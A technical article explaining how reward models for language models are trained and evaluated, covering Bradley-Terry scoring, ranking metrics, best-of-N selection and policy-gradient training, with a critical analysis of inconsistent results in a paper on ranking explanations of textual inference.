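# Ranking models that choose among explanations, and what ranking accuracy tells us about reward models for language models

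## Scorers, rankings and the two ways a reward model is used

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers fit it to human judgements so that they can use it where asking people would take too long. Most reward models are used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the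 rule that picks an action.

A scorer of this kind can also do the simpler job of ranking candidates. Search engines have long used learned scorers to rank pages, and the same approach works for explanations. A system may have several explanations of why one sentence follows from another, or of why a film might suit a particular viewer, and need to show the best one. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trains scorers to rank explanations and then uses their scores as rewards for training a language model.

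Developers usually test such a scorer by taking answers whose order of quality they know and counting how often the scorer puts them in the right order. A scorer that passes this test might still not lead to good text. Understanding why requires knowing how a scorer learns, what the ranking measures count, and how selection and training each use the scores.

### Learning a score from comparisons

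The training data for a reward model consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the answer that a judge preferred. Nobody supplies a score. The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

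Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. If A leads by one point, it wins 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with a two-point lead and 95% with a three-point lead.

Under this formula, the score difference is the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks A. It measures how reliably judges favour A, which is not quite the same as how much better A is. A trivial flaw that every judge notices can produce a larger score difference than a serious error that half of them miss.

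The logistic curve comes from an assumption about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality of each answer as uncertain and derives Bradley-Terry as the special case where the difference between two qualities follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve much like the normal one). Bradley-Terry is popular largely because it is convenient. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, the model is useful because it gives a simple loss, but it leaves out many sources of variation in what people prefer.

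A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and for one labelled pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the scorer gives both answers the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if the rejected answer leads by two points. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the scorer ranks in the wrong order, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect.

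In practice the scorer is a language model with a new last layer. In the usual construction, described by Lambert, the model reads the prompt and the answer together, and a small linear layer converts its internal state at the final token into one number. When only the last layer is trained, the fit reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

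Annotators often rank more than two answers at a time, since a ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 labelled pairs. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and scattering them through the training data made the scorer overfit, so the InstructGPT team put all the pairs from each prompt in a single update. Other losses use the whole ranked list instead of splitting it into pairs.

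The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. The constant can differ between prompts, so a score of 3.2 means nothing alone, and an answer that scores 3.2 on one prompt need not be better than an answer that scores 1.1 on another. Multiplying all the scores by ten keeps their order but makes the predicted probabilities far more extreme, which changes the loss. Training therefore teaches a Bradley-Terry scorer something about how far apart to place two answers. One can check the scorer's calibration by testing whether answers with a one-point lead win about 73% of their comparisons.

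The model also makes assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and the comparisons are independent and unaffected by who judges. Real preference data often violate these assumptions, since judges differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which is to multiply the score difference by a factor for each judge. The factor is larger the more closely a judge's choices follow the scores, and small for judges who choose almost at random.

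### Measuring an ordering

Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the scorer gives the better answer the higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as correct if the difference between the predicted scores has the same sign as the difference between the true ones. A scorer that gives the same score to two answers whose true scores differ therefore gets that pair wrong. Guessing between two answers is right 50% of the time.

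Ranking accuracy depends on the pairs used to measure it, and disagreement among the labels limits how high it can go. If only 73% of judges side with the majority on a certain kind of pair, even a scorer that always picks the majority's choice will match about 73% of the individual labels. An accuracy of 73% might therefore reflect a poor scorer on easy pairs or a perfect one on pairs that divide the judges.

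Accuracy also treats every pair alike. Take five explanations of why ice floats on water, with grades from 4 down to 0:

- A (grade 4): water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid, which pushes it up.
- B (grade 3): ice is less dense than water.
- C (grade 2): ice is lighter than water.
- D (grade 1): ice is cold, and cold things rise.
- E (grade 0): ships float too.

Five explanations make ten pairs. Suppose one scorer's only mistake is putting B above A, and another's is putting E above D. Each orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, an accuracy of 90%.

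Rank correlation doesn't distinguish the two scorers either. It measures the agreement between two orderings on a scale from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (identical order). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 for both scorers. Without ties, tau equals twice the ranking accuracy minus one. Spearman's rho uses the squared distance between each item's true and predicted positions, so one item far out of place lowers rho more than several items slightly out of place. Each scorer moves two items by one place, so both have a rho of 0.9.

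Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) does separate them. It comes from search, where a mistake at the top of the page matters more than one at the bottom. NDCG converts each grade g into a gain, commonly 2^g − 1, which gives the five explanations gains of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. It then divides the gain of the item in position i by the base-2 logarithm of i + 1, so the top position counts in full, the second at 63% and the fifth at 39%. The sum of these values is the list's discounted gain, which is divided by the sum for the perfect order so that the maximum score is 1.

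For the perfect order, the sum is 15 + 4.42 + 1.5 + 0.43 + 0, or 21.35. Swapping A and B lowers the sum to 18.39 and gives an NDCG of 0.86. Swapping D and E instead lowers it to 21.30 and gives an NDCG of 0.998.

| | Perfect order | A and B swapped | D and E swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
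| NDCG | 1 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Explanation in first place | A | B | A |

NDCG depends on the choice of gain, and the exponential gain is a convention. With the plain grade as the gain, the two imperfect scorers would get 0.95 and 0.994, which are much closer together. With the exponential gain, listing these five explanations in exactly the wrong order still gives 0.51, and shuffling them at random gives 0.72 on average. An NDCG of 0.8 on a short list like this one is therefore only a little better than chance, whereas a rank correlation of 0.8 is a strong result.

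### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The language model does not change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Showing a user the best of several ready-made explanations is the same operation with a fixed set of candidates. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring answers.

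Best-of-N depends only on which sampled answer scores highest, not on how large its lead is. Doubling the scores, squaring them (if they are positive) or replacing them with ranks does not change which answer is selected.

Suppose the system draws N of the five explanations at random, without repeats, and returns the one with the highest score. How much a ranking mistake affects the result depends on N. With N = 2, the scorer that swaps A and B is wrong only when it draws those two, which happens one time in ten. The scorer that swaps D and E is wrong equally often. Pairwise accuracy is the success rate of best-of-2. The scorer that swaps A and B picks the wrong explanation in three draws out of ten with N = 3, six out of ten with N = 4, and every time with N = 5. The other scorer makes no mistakes once N reaches three, because any three of these explanations include at least one that is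 better than both D and E. So two scorers with the same pairwise accuracy can be equally useful at N = 2 and differ greatly at N = 5. For large N, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list better reflects what the user gets.

This example is easy for the scorer in one way, because there are only five explanations it could score wrongly. A language model can produce vastly more answers, and a larger N makes the samples more likely to include one whose score is too high. Liu and colleagues warn that drawing more samples can therefore make the result worse when the reward model is flawed.

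### Training on the scores

The other main use changes the language model. Policy gradient methods repeat a short cycle, usually over thousands of batches of prompts:

1. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the score to be expected on that prompt. The remainder is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
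5. The changed policy writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

The common variants differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward, and limits how far a single update can move the probability of the policy's output. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

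Because of the baseline, a constant added to all the scores for one prompt drops out here as well, but the spacing between scores still affects the advantages. Suppose the policy writes the five explanations about ice and a scorer gives them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, matching their grades. Under RLOO the advantages are 2.5, 1.25, 0, −1.25 and −2.5. A second scorer that returns 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 ranks them in the same order, so it also has perfect accuracy and a perfect NDCG, and best-of-N would pick the same explanation every time. But each advantage is a hundred times smaller, which makes the policy gradient from that batch a hundred times smaller too.

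GRPO would remove this difference, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the two sets of advantages identical, but it would not correct uneven spacing between scores. A scorer that returns 4, 3.9, 3.8, 3.7 and 0 also ranks the five explanations perfectly, yet after GRPO's normalisation explanation A gets an advantage of 0.60 and explanation D, which claims that cold things rise, gets 0.40. Training then pushes the policy towards a bad explanation two thirds as strongly as towards the best one. Razin and colleagues base their theory of training speed on reward variance, the spread of scores among the answers that a policy is likely to give.

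### How far the policy has moved

Training purely for a higher score carries a risk. The scorer is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a policy that may change without limit can drift to answers that the scorer rates highly and people dislike. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy from before the training, the reference policy, and charge a penalty for moving away from it. The measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

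KL(policy, reference) = the average of log(p(y) / q(y)) over answers y that the policy gives,

where p(y) is the probability of the answer under the policy and q(y) its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two agree on every answer, and it grows as the policy shifts its weight to answers that the reference would seldom give. If the reference gives each of the five explanations with probability 0.2, a policy that gives A with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.1 each has a KL divergence of 0.38. A policy that always gives A has one of 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. Best-of-N also shifts which answers come out, so one can compute a KL divergence for it as well and compare selection and training at equal distance from the starting point.

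With the penalty, training aims to maximise

average score − τ × KL(policy, reference),

where τ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This formula lets us compare scorers that rank equally well. Suppose the reference policy gives each explanation with probability 0.2, so that its average grade is 2, and τ is 1. With scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the ideal policy gives A 64% of the time and E about 1%, and the average grade rises to 3.45. With scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, it gives A 20.4% of the time and E 19.6%, and the average grade is 2.02. The policy has barely changed, although the ranking was perfect and the optimisation ran to completion. A developer who noticed this could divide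 τ by 100 and recover the first result exactly. With scores of 4, 3.9, 3.8, 3.7 and 0, the average grade is 2.61, and most of the gain comes from avoiding E. Changing τ can't recover the first result here, because it rescales all the gaps between scores by the same factor and so leaves them uneven.

Lambert reports that many developers switch the penalty off when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. There is more reason for caution when the reward comes from a learned scorer.

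### Why ranking became the usual test

There are good practical reasons to test only the order of scores, even if training depends on their spacing.

People find it easier to compare answers than to grade them, because grading requires a scale that all graders read the same way, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. Comparing is also easier than writing an answer. Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to capture in one example answer, though most people can say which of two answers has more of them. Developers often discard information about the strength of a preference. Many annotation forms ask how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but the training set records only which answer was preferred. Meta used preference strength in its loss for Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

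A ranking test also doesn't require a true score, which nobody knows for most prompts. Developers set aside some of the labelled comparisons and count how many the scorer gets right. They have already paid for these labels, which are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

The alternative to scoring stored pairs is to train a language model with each candidate reward model and have people judge the results. This takes far more compute than scoring a few thousand pairs, because PPO keeps up to four large models in use at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model and the network that predicts the reward) and must generate new answers throughout training. Many teams that can't afford human labels use a published reward model, and they need a way to choose one before training. Razin and colleagues observe that reward model benchmarks rely mostly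 on accuracy.

They also call accuracy a natural yardstick. It indicates how likely raising the reward model's score is to raise true quality too, and a scorer that often ranks worse answers above better ones misdirects the policy. But accuracy may not be enough. Benchmark pairs usually come from other language models, while training applies the scorer to the answers of one particular policy, and those answers change as the policy learns. Liu and colleagues add that optimisation favours answers with high scores, including any that the scorer overrates, and that these may be rare or absent in the comparisons used to test it. They conclude that accuracy on held-out pairs cannot by itself guarantee good behaviour after training. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour alongside accuracy.

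Razin and colleagues note that in some earlier experiments, more accurate reward models did not produce stronger language models. Whether a better ranker yields better text should depend on how it is used. For best-of-N, it should matter whether the scorer correctly ranks the answers competing for first place. For policy gradient, the distances between scores should matter too, as should how reliable the ranking and distances remain as the policy moves away from its starting point.

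## Ranking graded explanations of textual inference

Bailleux and colleagues train their scorers on textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). For the premise "A man is playing guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "A musician is performing", the correct label is entailment. The scorer receives both sentences, the correct label and a candidate explanation of that label, and returns one number for the explanation's quality.

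Their main claim is that a regression loss, which trains the scorer to match each explanation's grade as closely as possible, gives good and bad explanations nearly the same score, leaving PPO with almost no training signal. They argue that ranking losses keep the scores apart and so make better rewards. Their results fit this account, but some of the reported numbers contradict each other, and the mathematics of the losses doesn't predict such a large difference.

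### Five candidates for each inference

The human explanations come from e-SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers explained the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), e-SNLI has three explanations for each pair in its development and test sets but only one for each training pair. Automatic evaluation is unreliable on this dataset, so researchers usually compare a system's output with 50 to 100 of the human explanations by hand. A learned scorer could save that work, but it can't learn to rank from one explanation per pair.

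Bailleux and colleagues therefore add four worse candidates to each human explanation. The human explanation forms the gold tier, and templates produce the good, fair, poor and nonsense tiers. The fair template for an entailment reads "The premise supports the hypothesis", the poor template names the wrong label, and the nonsense template is about something unrelated. A program draws a grade for each candidate at random from its tier's range. The table gives the ranges, the candidates for the guitar example, and the scores from two scorers, one trained by regression and the other with a ranking loss called ListNet.

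| Tier | Range of grades | Explanation | Regression score | ListNet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.70–1.00 | Playing guitar on stage is a form of musical performance. | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Good | 0.50–0.85 | The premise entails the hypothesis: playing guitar = performing music. | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Fair | 0.30–0.70 | The premise supports the hypothesis. | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Poor | 0.10–0.50 | Contradiction: man ≠ musician. | 0.49 | 0.32 |
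| Nonsense | 0.00–0.30 | Penguin migration patterns suggest umbrella distribution. | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The program then adjusts each grade. It adds 0.05 if the explanation mentions the label, 0.03 if it contains a word such as "because", and 0.02 if it shares enough words with the two sentences. It subtracts 0.10 from a gold or good explanation of fewer than 15 words, a rule that would penalise the ten-word human explanation in the table. It also subtracts 0.30 for gibberish outside the nonsense tier.

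The grade ranges of neighbouring tiers overlap on purpose, to imitate disagreement between judges. Before the adjustments, a good explanation gets a higher grade than the gold one about 11% of the time, and a nonsense explanation gets a higher grade than the poor one about 17% of the time. The ranges of tiers further apart don't overlap. On average, the grades agree with the order of the tiers on about 95% of the ten pairs.

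The two scorers differ mainly in how far apart their scores are. The regression scores in the table cover a range of only 0.03, compared with 0.78 for ListNet. In this example, the regression scorer still puts nine of the ten pairs in the right order and ties the other pair, gold and good, to two decimal places, although Bailleux and colleagues write that it loses the ranking. A system that showed users the top explanation would pick either the gold or the good one.

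### Losses for pairs and for lists

Regression treats each explanation separately and minimises the average squared difference between its score f and its grade y. Ranking losses instead compare explanations of the same inference.

Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes two that he and his colleagues at Microsoft developed for web search. RankNet uses pairs:

RankNet loss = the sum of −log σ(f_i − f_j) over all pairs in which explanation i has the higher grade

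The RankNet loss is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over every pair in the list. In the guitar example, the ListNet scorer's scores for the gold and fair explanations differ by 0.39, which gives this pair a RankNet loss of 0.52. The regression scorer's scores differ by 0.01, and the loss is 0.69, almost the same as for a tie. The loss keeps falling as the scores of a correctly ordered pair move further apart, so RankNet sets no upper limit on the spread of the scores.

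Like ranking accuracy, RankNet counts all pairs equally. Burges shows why this can be a problem, using a list of search results that has 13 wrongly ordered pairs. Moving the top relevant result down three places and the lowest relevant result up five reduces the errors to 11, but makes the list worse for a user who reads only the top. NDCG captures this difference, but developers can't train on it directly because a small change in the scores usually leaves the order and NDCG unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

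LambdaRank gets round this by weighting RankNet's gradient. For a pair in which explanation i has the higher grade, training pushes the two scores apart with a force of

|change in NDCG from swapping i and j| / (1 + e^(f_i − f_j))

NDCG changes by 0.138 if we swap the best two of the five explanations of why ice floats, and by 0.002 if we swap the worst two. When the scorer gives both members of a pair the same score, LambdaRank halves this change, so the force is 0.069 for the top pair and 0.001 for the bottom pair. Bailleux and colleagues name LambdaRank in their abstract and give its formula, but their comparisons of losses include no results for it. They report ApproxNDCG instead, which trains on a smooth approximation of NDCG.

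ListNet uses the whole list at once. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, proposed it after arguing that pairwise methods ignore the fact that ranking concerns lists. It converts the grades and the scores into two sets of probabilities, each representing the chance that an item comes first:

P_y(i) = e^(y_i) / the sum of e^(y_j) over the list

P_f(i) = e^(f_i) / the sum of e^(f_j) over the list

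ListNet loss = −the sum of P_y(i) × log P_f(i) over the list

Bailleux and colleagues also give grades for a slightly reworded version of the guitar example: 0.92, 0.71, 0.58, 0.32 and 0.14. These become target probabilities of 28%, 23%, 20%, 16% and 13%. The ListNet scores in the table give 29%, 23%, 19%, 16% and 13%, for a loss of 1.573, the lowest possible to three decimal places. The regression scores give about 20% for each explanation and a loss of 1.607, close to the 1.609 that five identical scores would give.

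### Results by loss

The table below shows the main results for the losses. The row for binary preferences shows results for the Bradley-Terry model. The first three columns of figures describe the scorer, which Bailleux and colleagues identify as RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. Score separation is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by that of the grades. The last three columns describe PPO training with the scorer as the reward model.

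| Loss | NDCG@5 | Spearman's rho | Separation | PPO steps to convergence | Quality out of 5 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.789 | 0.512 | 0.089 | no convergence | 2.9 | 34% |
| Binary preferences | 0.815 | 0.547 | 0.124 | 3,200 | 3.2 | 18% |
| RankNet | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.341 | 1,800 | not reported | not reported |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.874 | 0.721 | 0.523 | 1,400 | not reported | not reported |
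| ListNet | 0.996 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9% |

NDCG@5 covers the first five positions, which is the whole list here. Bailleux and colleagues don't specify the gain they used. On the ice explanations, random ordering averages 0.72 with the exponential gain and 0.81 with the plain grades, so regression's 0.789 might be slightly above chance or slightly below it. The regression scorer's rank correlation of 0.512 is easier to interpret, since it is much better than chance and much worse than ListNet's.

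Separation rises with rank correlation in every row, so the table can't show whether PPO benefited from more widely spread scores or from a better order. Distinguishing the two would require scorers that produce the same order with different spreads.

The spread could plausibly have a large effect in this setup. The policy was GPT-2 medium, OpenAI's 2019 model with 355 million parameters, and the KL penalty had a τ of 0.1. If that policy starts out equally likely to give the gold and the nonsense explanation, the ideal policy under the regression scores is 1.35 times as likely to give the gold one. Under the ListNet scores, it is about 2,400 times as likely. A developer could close most of this gap by multiplying the regression scores by 26, but Bailleux and colleagues don't report trying that.

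They also compare PPO with simpler ways of producing explanations. A model that generates explanations without a reward scores 3.1 out of 5 for quality and makes errors in 28% of cases. Generating several explanations and choosing one with the scorer raises quality to 3.8 and lowers errors to 15%. PPO with the ranking reward reaches a quality of 4.1, with errors in 9% of cases. Selection alone therefore accounts for 0.7 of the one-point improvement in quality, without changing the model that writes the explanations.

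The reliability of these quality figures is hard to judge because Bailleux and colleagues don't say who or what gave the marks out of 5, how many explanations the marks cover, or what counts as an error. They also don't define convergence. Their PPO settings specify 3,000 steps, yet they report that the run with binary preferences converged at step 3,200.

### Should regression compress the scores?

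Squared error is lowest when each score equals the average grade of all the explanations that look the same to the scorer. If the text determines the grade, this average is the grade itself, and the scores have the same spread as the grades. Regression pulls scores towards the middle only when the text leaves the grade uncertain. A scorer that predicts a quarter of the variance in the grades has a separation of 0.5, the square root of a quarter.

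ListNet's loss is lowest when its two sets of probabilities match. If the text determines the grades, this happens when every score equals the grade plus some constant, so the scores again have the full spread of the grades. Uncertainty also shrinks the spread of ListNet's scores. Suppose a scorer can't distinguish two explanations graded 0.9 and 0.1. Regression will score both 0.5, and ListNet will also give them equal scores. The losses alone therefore don't explain why the separation on the same data is 0.089 for regression and 0.920 for ListNet.

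These data should also be easy for regression, because most candidates come from templates. A regression scorer that recognises only an explanation's tier and returns the midpoint of that tier's range has just five numbers to learn. If we use the published ranges without the adjustments, the grades have a standard deviation of about 0.27 and this scorer has a separation of 0.93.

The reported regression scorer also seems to be far from the minimum of its loss, where the correlation between scores and grades equals the separation. The reported rank correlation is 0.512, but the separation is only 0.089. If the ordinary correlation is close to the rank correlation, spreading the scores almost six times as far around their average would reduce the squared error. The last linear layer could do this by increasing its weights and adjusting its constant term.

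A weak gradient doesn't obviously explain the failure either. At the compressed scores in the guitar example, the gradient with respect to the gold score is 0.16 for the squared error averaged over the five candidates and 0.08 for ListNet's loss, so regression initially pushes the gold score up more strongly. The cause may be the training settings, the code or the way the grades entered the loss, but we can't tell which from the published information. The team has released a regression scorer on Hugging Face as *LLM judge reward model*, but they built it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which the paper doesn't use, so testing it wouldn't identify the cause.

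In other comparisons, regression has done as well as Bradley-Terry training or better. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two methods on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human annotators graded answers and also stated preferences between them. Regression did better by a large margin across the base models in the study. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the preference version of the dataset leaves out pairs that annotators found indistinguishable, but both versions use the same underlying answers. An earlier comparison on models with around 70 billion parameters found the two methods about equally good.

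*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested another alternative to pairwise training, in which scorers learned to classify single answers. The researchers then used the scorers to choose the best of 500 answers. Classification generally improved the chosen answers more than Bradley-Terry training did, as measured by a separate score that the researchers treated as the truth. Training on one answer at a time can therefore produce a useful reward model. Neither study used ListNet, so it may still have an advantage on graded lists.

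### Contradictions in the reported numbers

Bailleux and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.043 for the regression scores and 0.481 for the true grades. With these spreads, the differences between scores and grades must have a standard deviation of at least 0.438, even if the two correlate perfectly, so the average squared error is at least 0.19. The reported training loss for regression is lower, at 0.034.

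The figure of 0.481 is doubtful. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, and reaching 0.5 requires half of them to be 0 and half to be 1. Grades spread over five tiers can't come close to that. Even with the 0.27 implied by the published ranges, the lowest possible squared error is about 0.05. A training loss of 0.034 would fit a regression scorer whose scores were spread much more widely. If such a scorer predicted average grades correctly, its separation would be about 0.73. The training loss and the spreads may come from different sets of explanations, but both sets should follow the same construction.

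ListNet has a similar problem. For any five grades between 0 and 1, the published formula gives a loss of at least about 1.49, but the reported training loss falls from 0.428 to 0.132. The code may use a rescaled loss, or one that subtracts the minimum. Either would affect how to interpret the comparison between losses, since rescaling the grades inside ListNet can change how widely the scores spread.

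The strongest result for ListNet is also reported inconsistently. In the main comparison, RoBERTa trained with ListNet has an NDCG@5 of 0.996 and a separation of 0.920. In the appendix, the same model with the same loss has 0.891 and 0.765. To three decimal places, the main comparison's rows for regression, RankNet and ApproxNDCG match the appendix results for DeBERTa-v3, a different language model with 184 million parameters. The main table therefore appears to combine results from two models.

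On DeBERTa-v3 alone, NDCG@5 is 0.789 for regression, 0.856 for RankNet, 0.874 for ApproxNDCG and 0.912 for ListNet. The separations, in the same order, are 0.089, 0.341, 0.523 and 0.847. The order of the losses stays the same, but ListNet's lead over ApproxNDCG in NDCG@5 shrinks from 0.122 to 0.038. The order also holds on all four datasets for which Bailleux and colleagues give separate results.

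ListNet, with a listwise loss, beats RankNet, with a pairwise loss, on every dataset. On MultiNLI, which covers ten genres of text, ListNet has an NDCG@5 of 0.889 and RankNet 0.823. These results don't support another of the paper's conclusions, that pairwise losses cope better with noisy natural annotations.

The pairwise results are also inconsistent with the rank correlations. On 200 held-out inferences, with ten pairs each, ListNet orders 87% of pairs correctly, RankNet 76% and regression 62%. But regression's reported Kendall's tau on 10,000 e-SNLI inferences is 0.412, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71%. The difference of nine percentage points is too large to be chance variation in 2,000 comparisons, but different underlying models might explain it.

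### What a scorer can learn from templates

If all the numbers were correct, they would show that a scorer can tell a human explanation from four kinds of template text and put the five kinds in a fixed order. Bailleux and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the order of the synthetic tiers by design and that templates may not capture the variety of real errors. They call part of their evaluation "human validation", but no person ranked the five candidates. The 87% agreement between human annotators that they cite comes from the earlier e-SNLI project, before the tiers existed, so it can't confirm their order.

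A scorer could do well here without reading the premise or the hypothesis, because each tier's templates use phrases that identify it. Even the poor tier, which names the wrong label, has its own wording. Its template for an entailment begins "This is a contradiction because the premise and hypothesis are different", while a good explanation of a real contradiction begins "These statements contradict". Training a scorer on the explanations alone would test for this, but Bailleux and colleagues don't report such a test.

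This would also help explain why larger models gain so little. Four models with between 2.7 and 7 billion parameters all score 1.000 on NDCG@5 and rank correlation. Bailleux and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results to good data, but an easy task would also produce them. When they tested the method using tiers with separate ranges, it scored perfectly on every measure, and they labelled that version "too easy". With overlapping ranges, the rank correlation was 0.874.

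The gold tier may not be entirely human either. The list of templates includes one for gold explanations, which quotes the whole premise and the whole hypothesis and says that the first supports the second. The example from Delta-NLI, another of the four datasets, follows this template and adds a sentence about the key evidence. *NILE* (2020) describes an inference system whose developers removed explanations of this kind from e-SNLI. They considered an explanation uninformative if it contained the full text of the premise or the hypothesis, and dropping those examples left about 532,000 for training.

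PPO is harder for the scorer because GPT-2's explanations are neither written by humans nor made from these templates. They may be fluent and relevant but wrong, or correct but poorly written. The scorer's training data included no bad human explanations ranked below good ones for the same inference, so it had no direct training in such distinctions. It might reward anything that doesn't resemble a template. The reported increase in quality from 2.9 to 4.1 would be good evidence against this if readers knew how the scores were produced.

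### A scorer trained on people's judgements

An older experiment used much more realistic candidates. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues asked GPT-3 to write five explanations for each inference. One was the greedy output, which takes the most likely next word at each step, and the other four were random samples. Three crowd workers marked each explanation as acceptable or not. The team collected about 19,000 judgements of 6,200 explanations and used most of them to train a 3-billion-parameter model to predict whether people would accept an explanation.

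The trained model then chose one of the five explanations. A choice counted as successful only if all three workers had accepted that explanation. The team also collected judgements from new workers to see whether the model had merely learned the habits of the first group.

| How the explanation was chosen | Original workers | New workers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest probability under GPT-3 | 32.0% | 31.6% |
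| Scorer that reads only the explanation | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| Scorer that reads the inference and the explanation | 38.7% | 35.0% |
| At least one of the five was acceptable | 52.4% | 46.4% |

The last row is the ceiling for any selection method. The full scorer covers 64% of the distance from random choice to this ceiling with the original workers and 65% with the new ones. It has learned something about what people accept, but it still misses many acceptable explanations. For about half of the inferences, none of the five candidates is acceptable, so a better scorer would not help.

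The scorer that reads only the explanation achieves two thirds of the full scorer's improvement over random choice. Surface qualities such as grammar probably account for much of this. Across individual explanations, acceptability had a rank correlation of 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the label, 0.17 with factual accuracy and only 0.05 with new information. If surface qualities help this much in ranking GPT-3's explanations, they could help much more in the template experiment, where each tier has its own fixed wording.

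Wiegreffe and colleagues also had people compare GPT-3's explanations with the human ones from e-SNLI. When the researchers prompted GPT-3 with examples they had written carefully, people preferred the e-SNLI explanation in 49.6% of comparisons and GPT-3's greedy explanation in 40.7%, with the rest tied. Using the scorer to choose GPT-3's explanation raised its share to 43.2%. The judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with Krippendorff's alpha values of 0.2 and 0.14 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Ranking an e-SNLI explanation above a template is therefore reasonable, but people often prefer the alternative when it is a real attempt at an explanation.

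Wiegreffe and colleagues used their scorer only to select explanations. They didn't train GPT-3 on its scores, so nobody knows whether the scorer would also have made a good reward model. They also found that GPT-3 could explain an answer it hadn't given as convincingly as one it had, so the fact that people accept an explanation doesn't show that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Nobody appears to have asked people to rank the candidates built by Bailleux and colleagues, who list checking their synthetic grades against human judgement as future work. Recent studies of other kinds of explanation suggest what such a check would involve. For *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), seven people and several language models wrote explanations, and two people and GPT-4o judged whether they were good or bad. To compare the human and model explanations fairly, the researchers didn't treat the human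 ones as the gold standard.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared how people and language models rate explanations of recommendations. Average ratings were similar in most conditions, but people and models agreed on the rank of only one condition, the baseline. People also disagreed with each other much more than the models did. Both rated longer explanations higher, with a rank correlation between rating and word count of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. A scorer fitted to such ratings could learn to reward length. Bailleux and colleagues build a similar preference into their grades by subtracting 0.10 from short gold and good explanations.

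## Choosing ready-made explanations for recommendations

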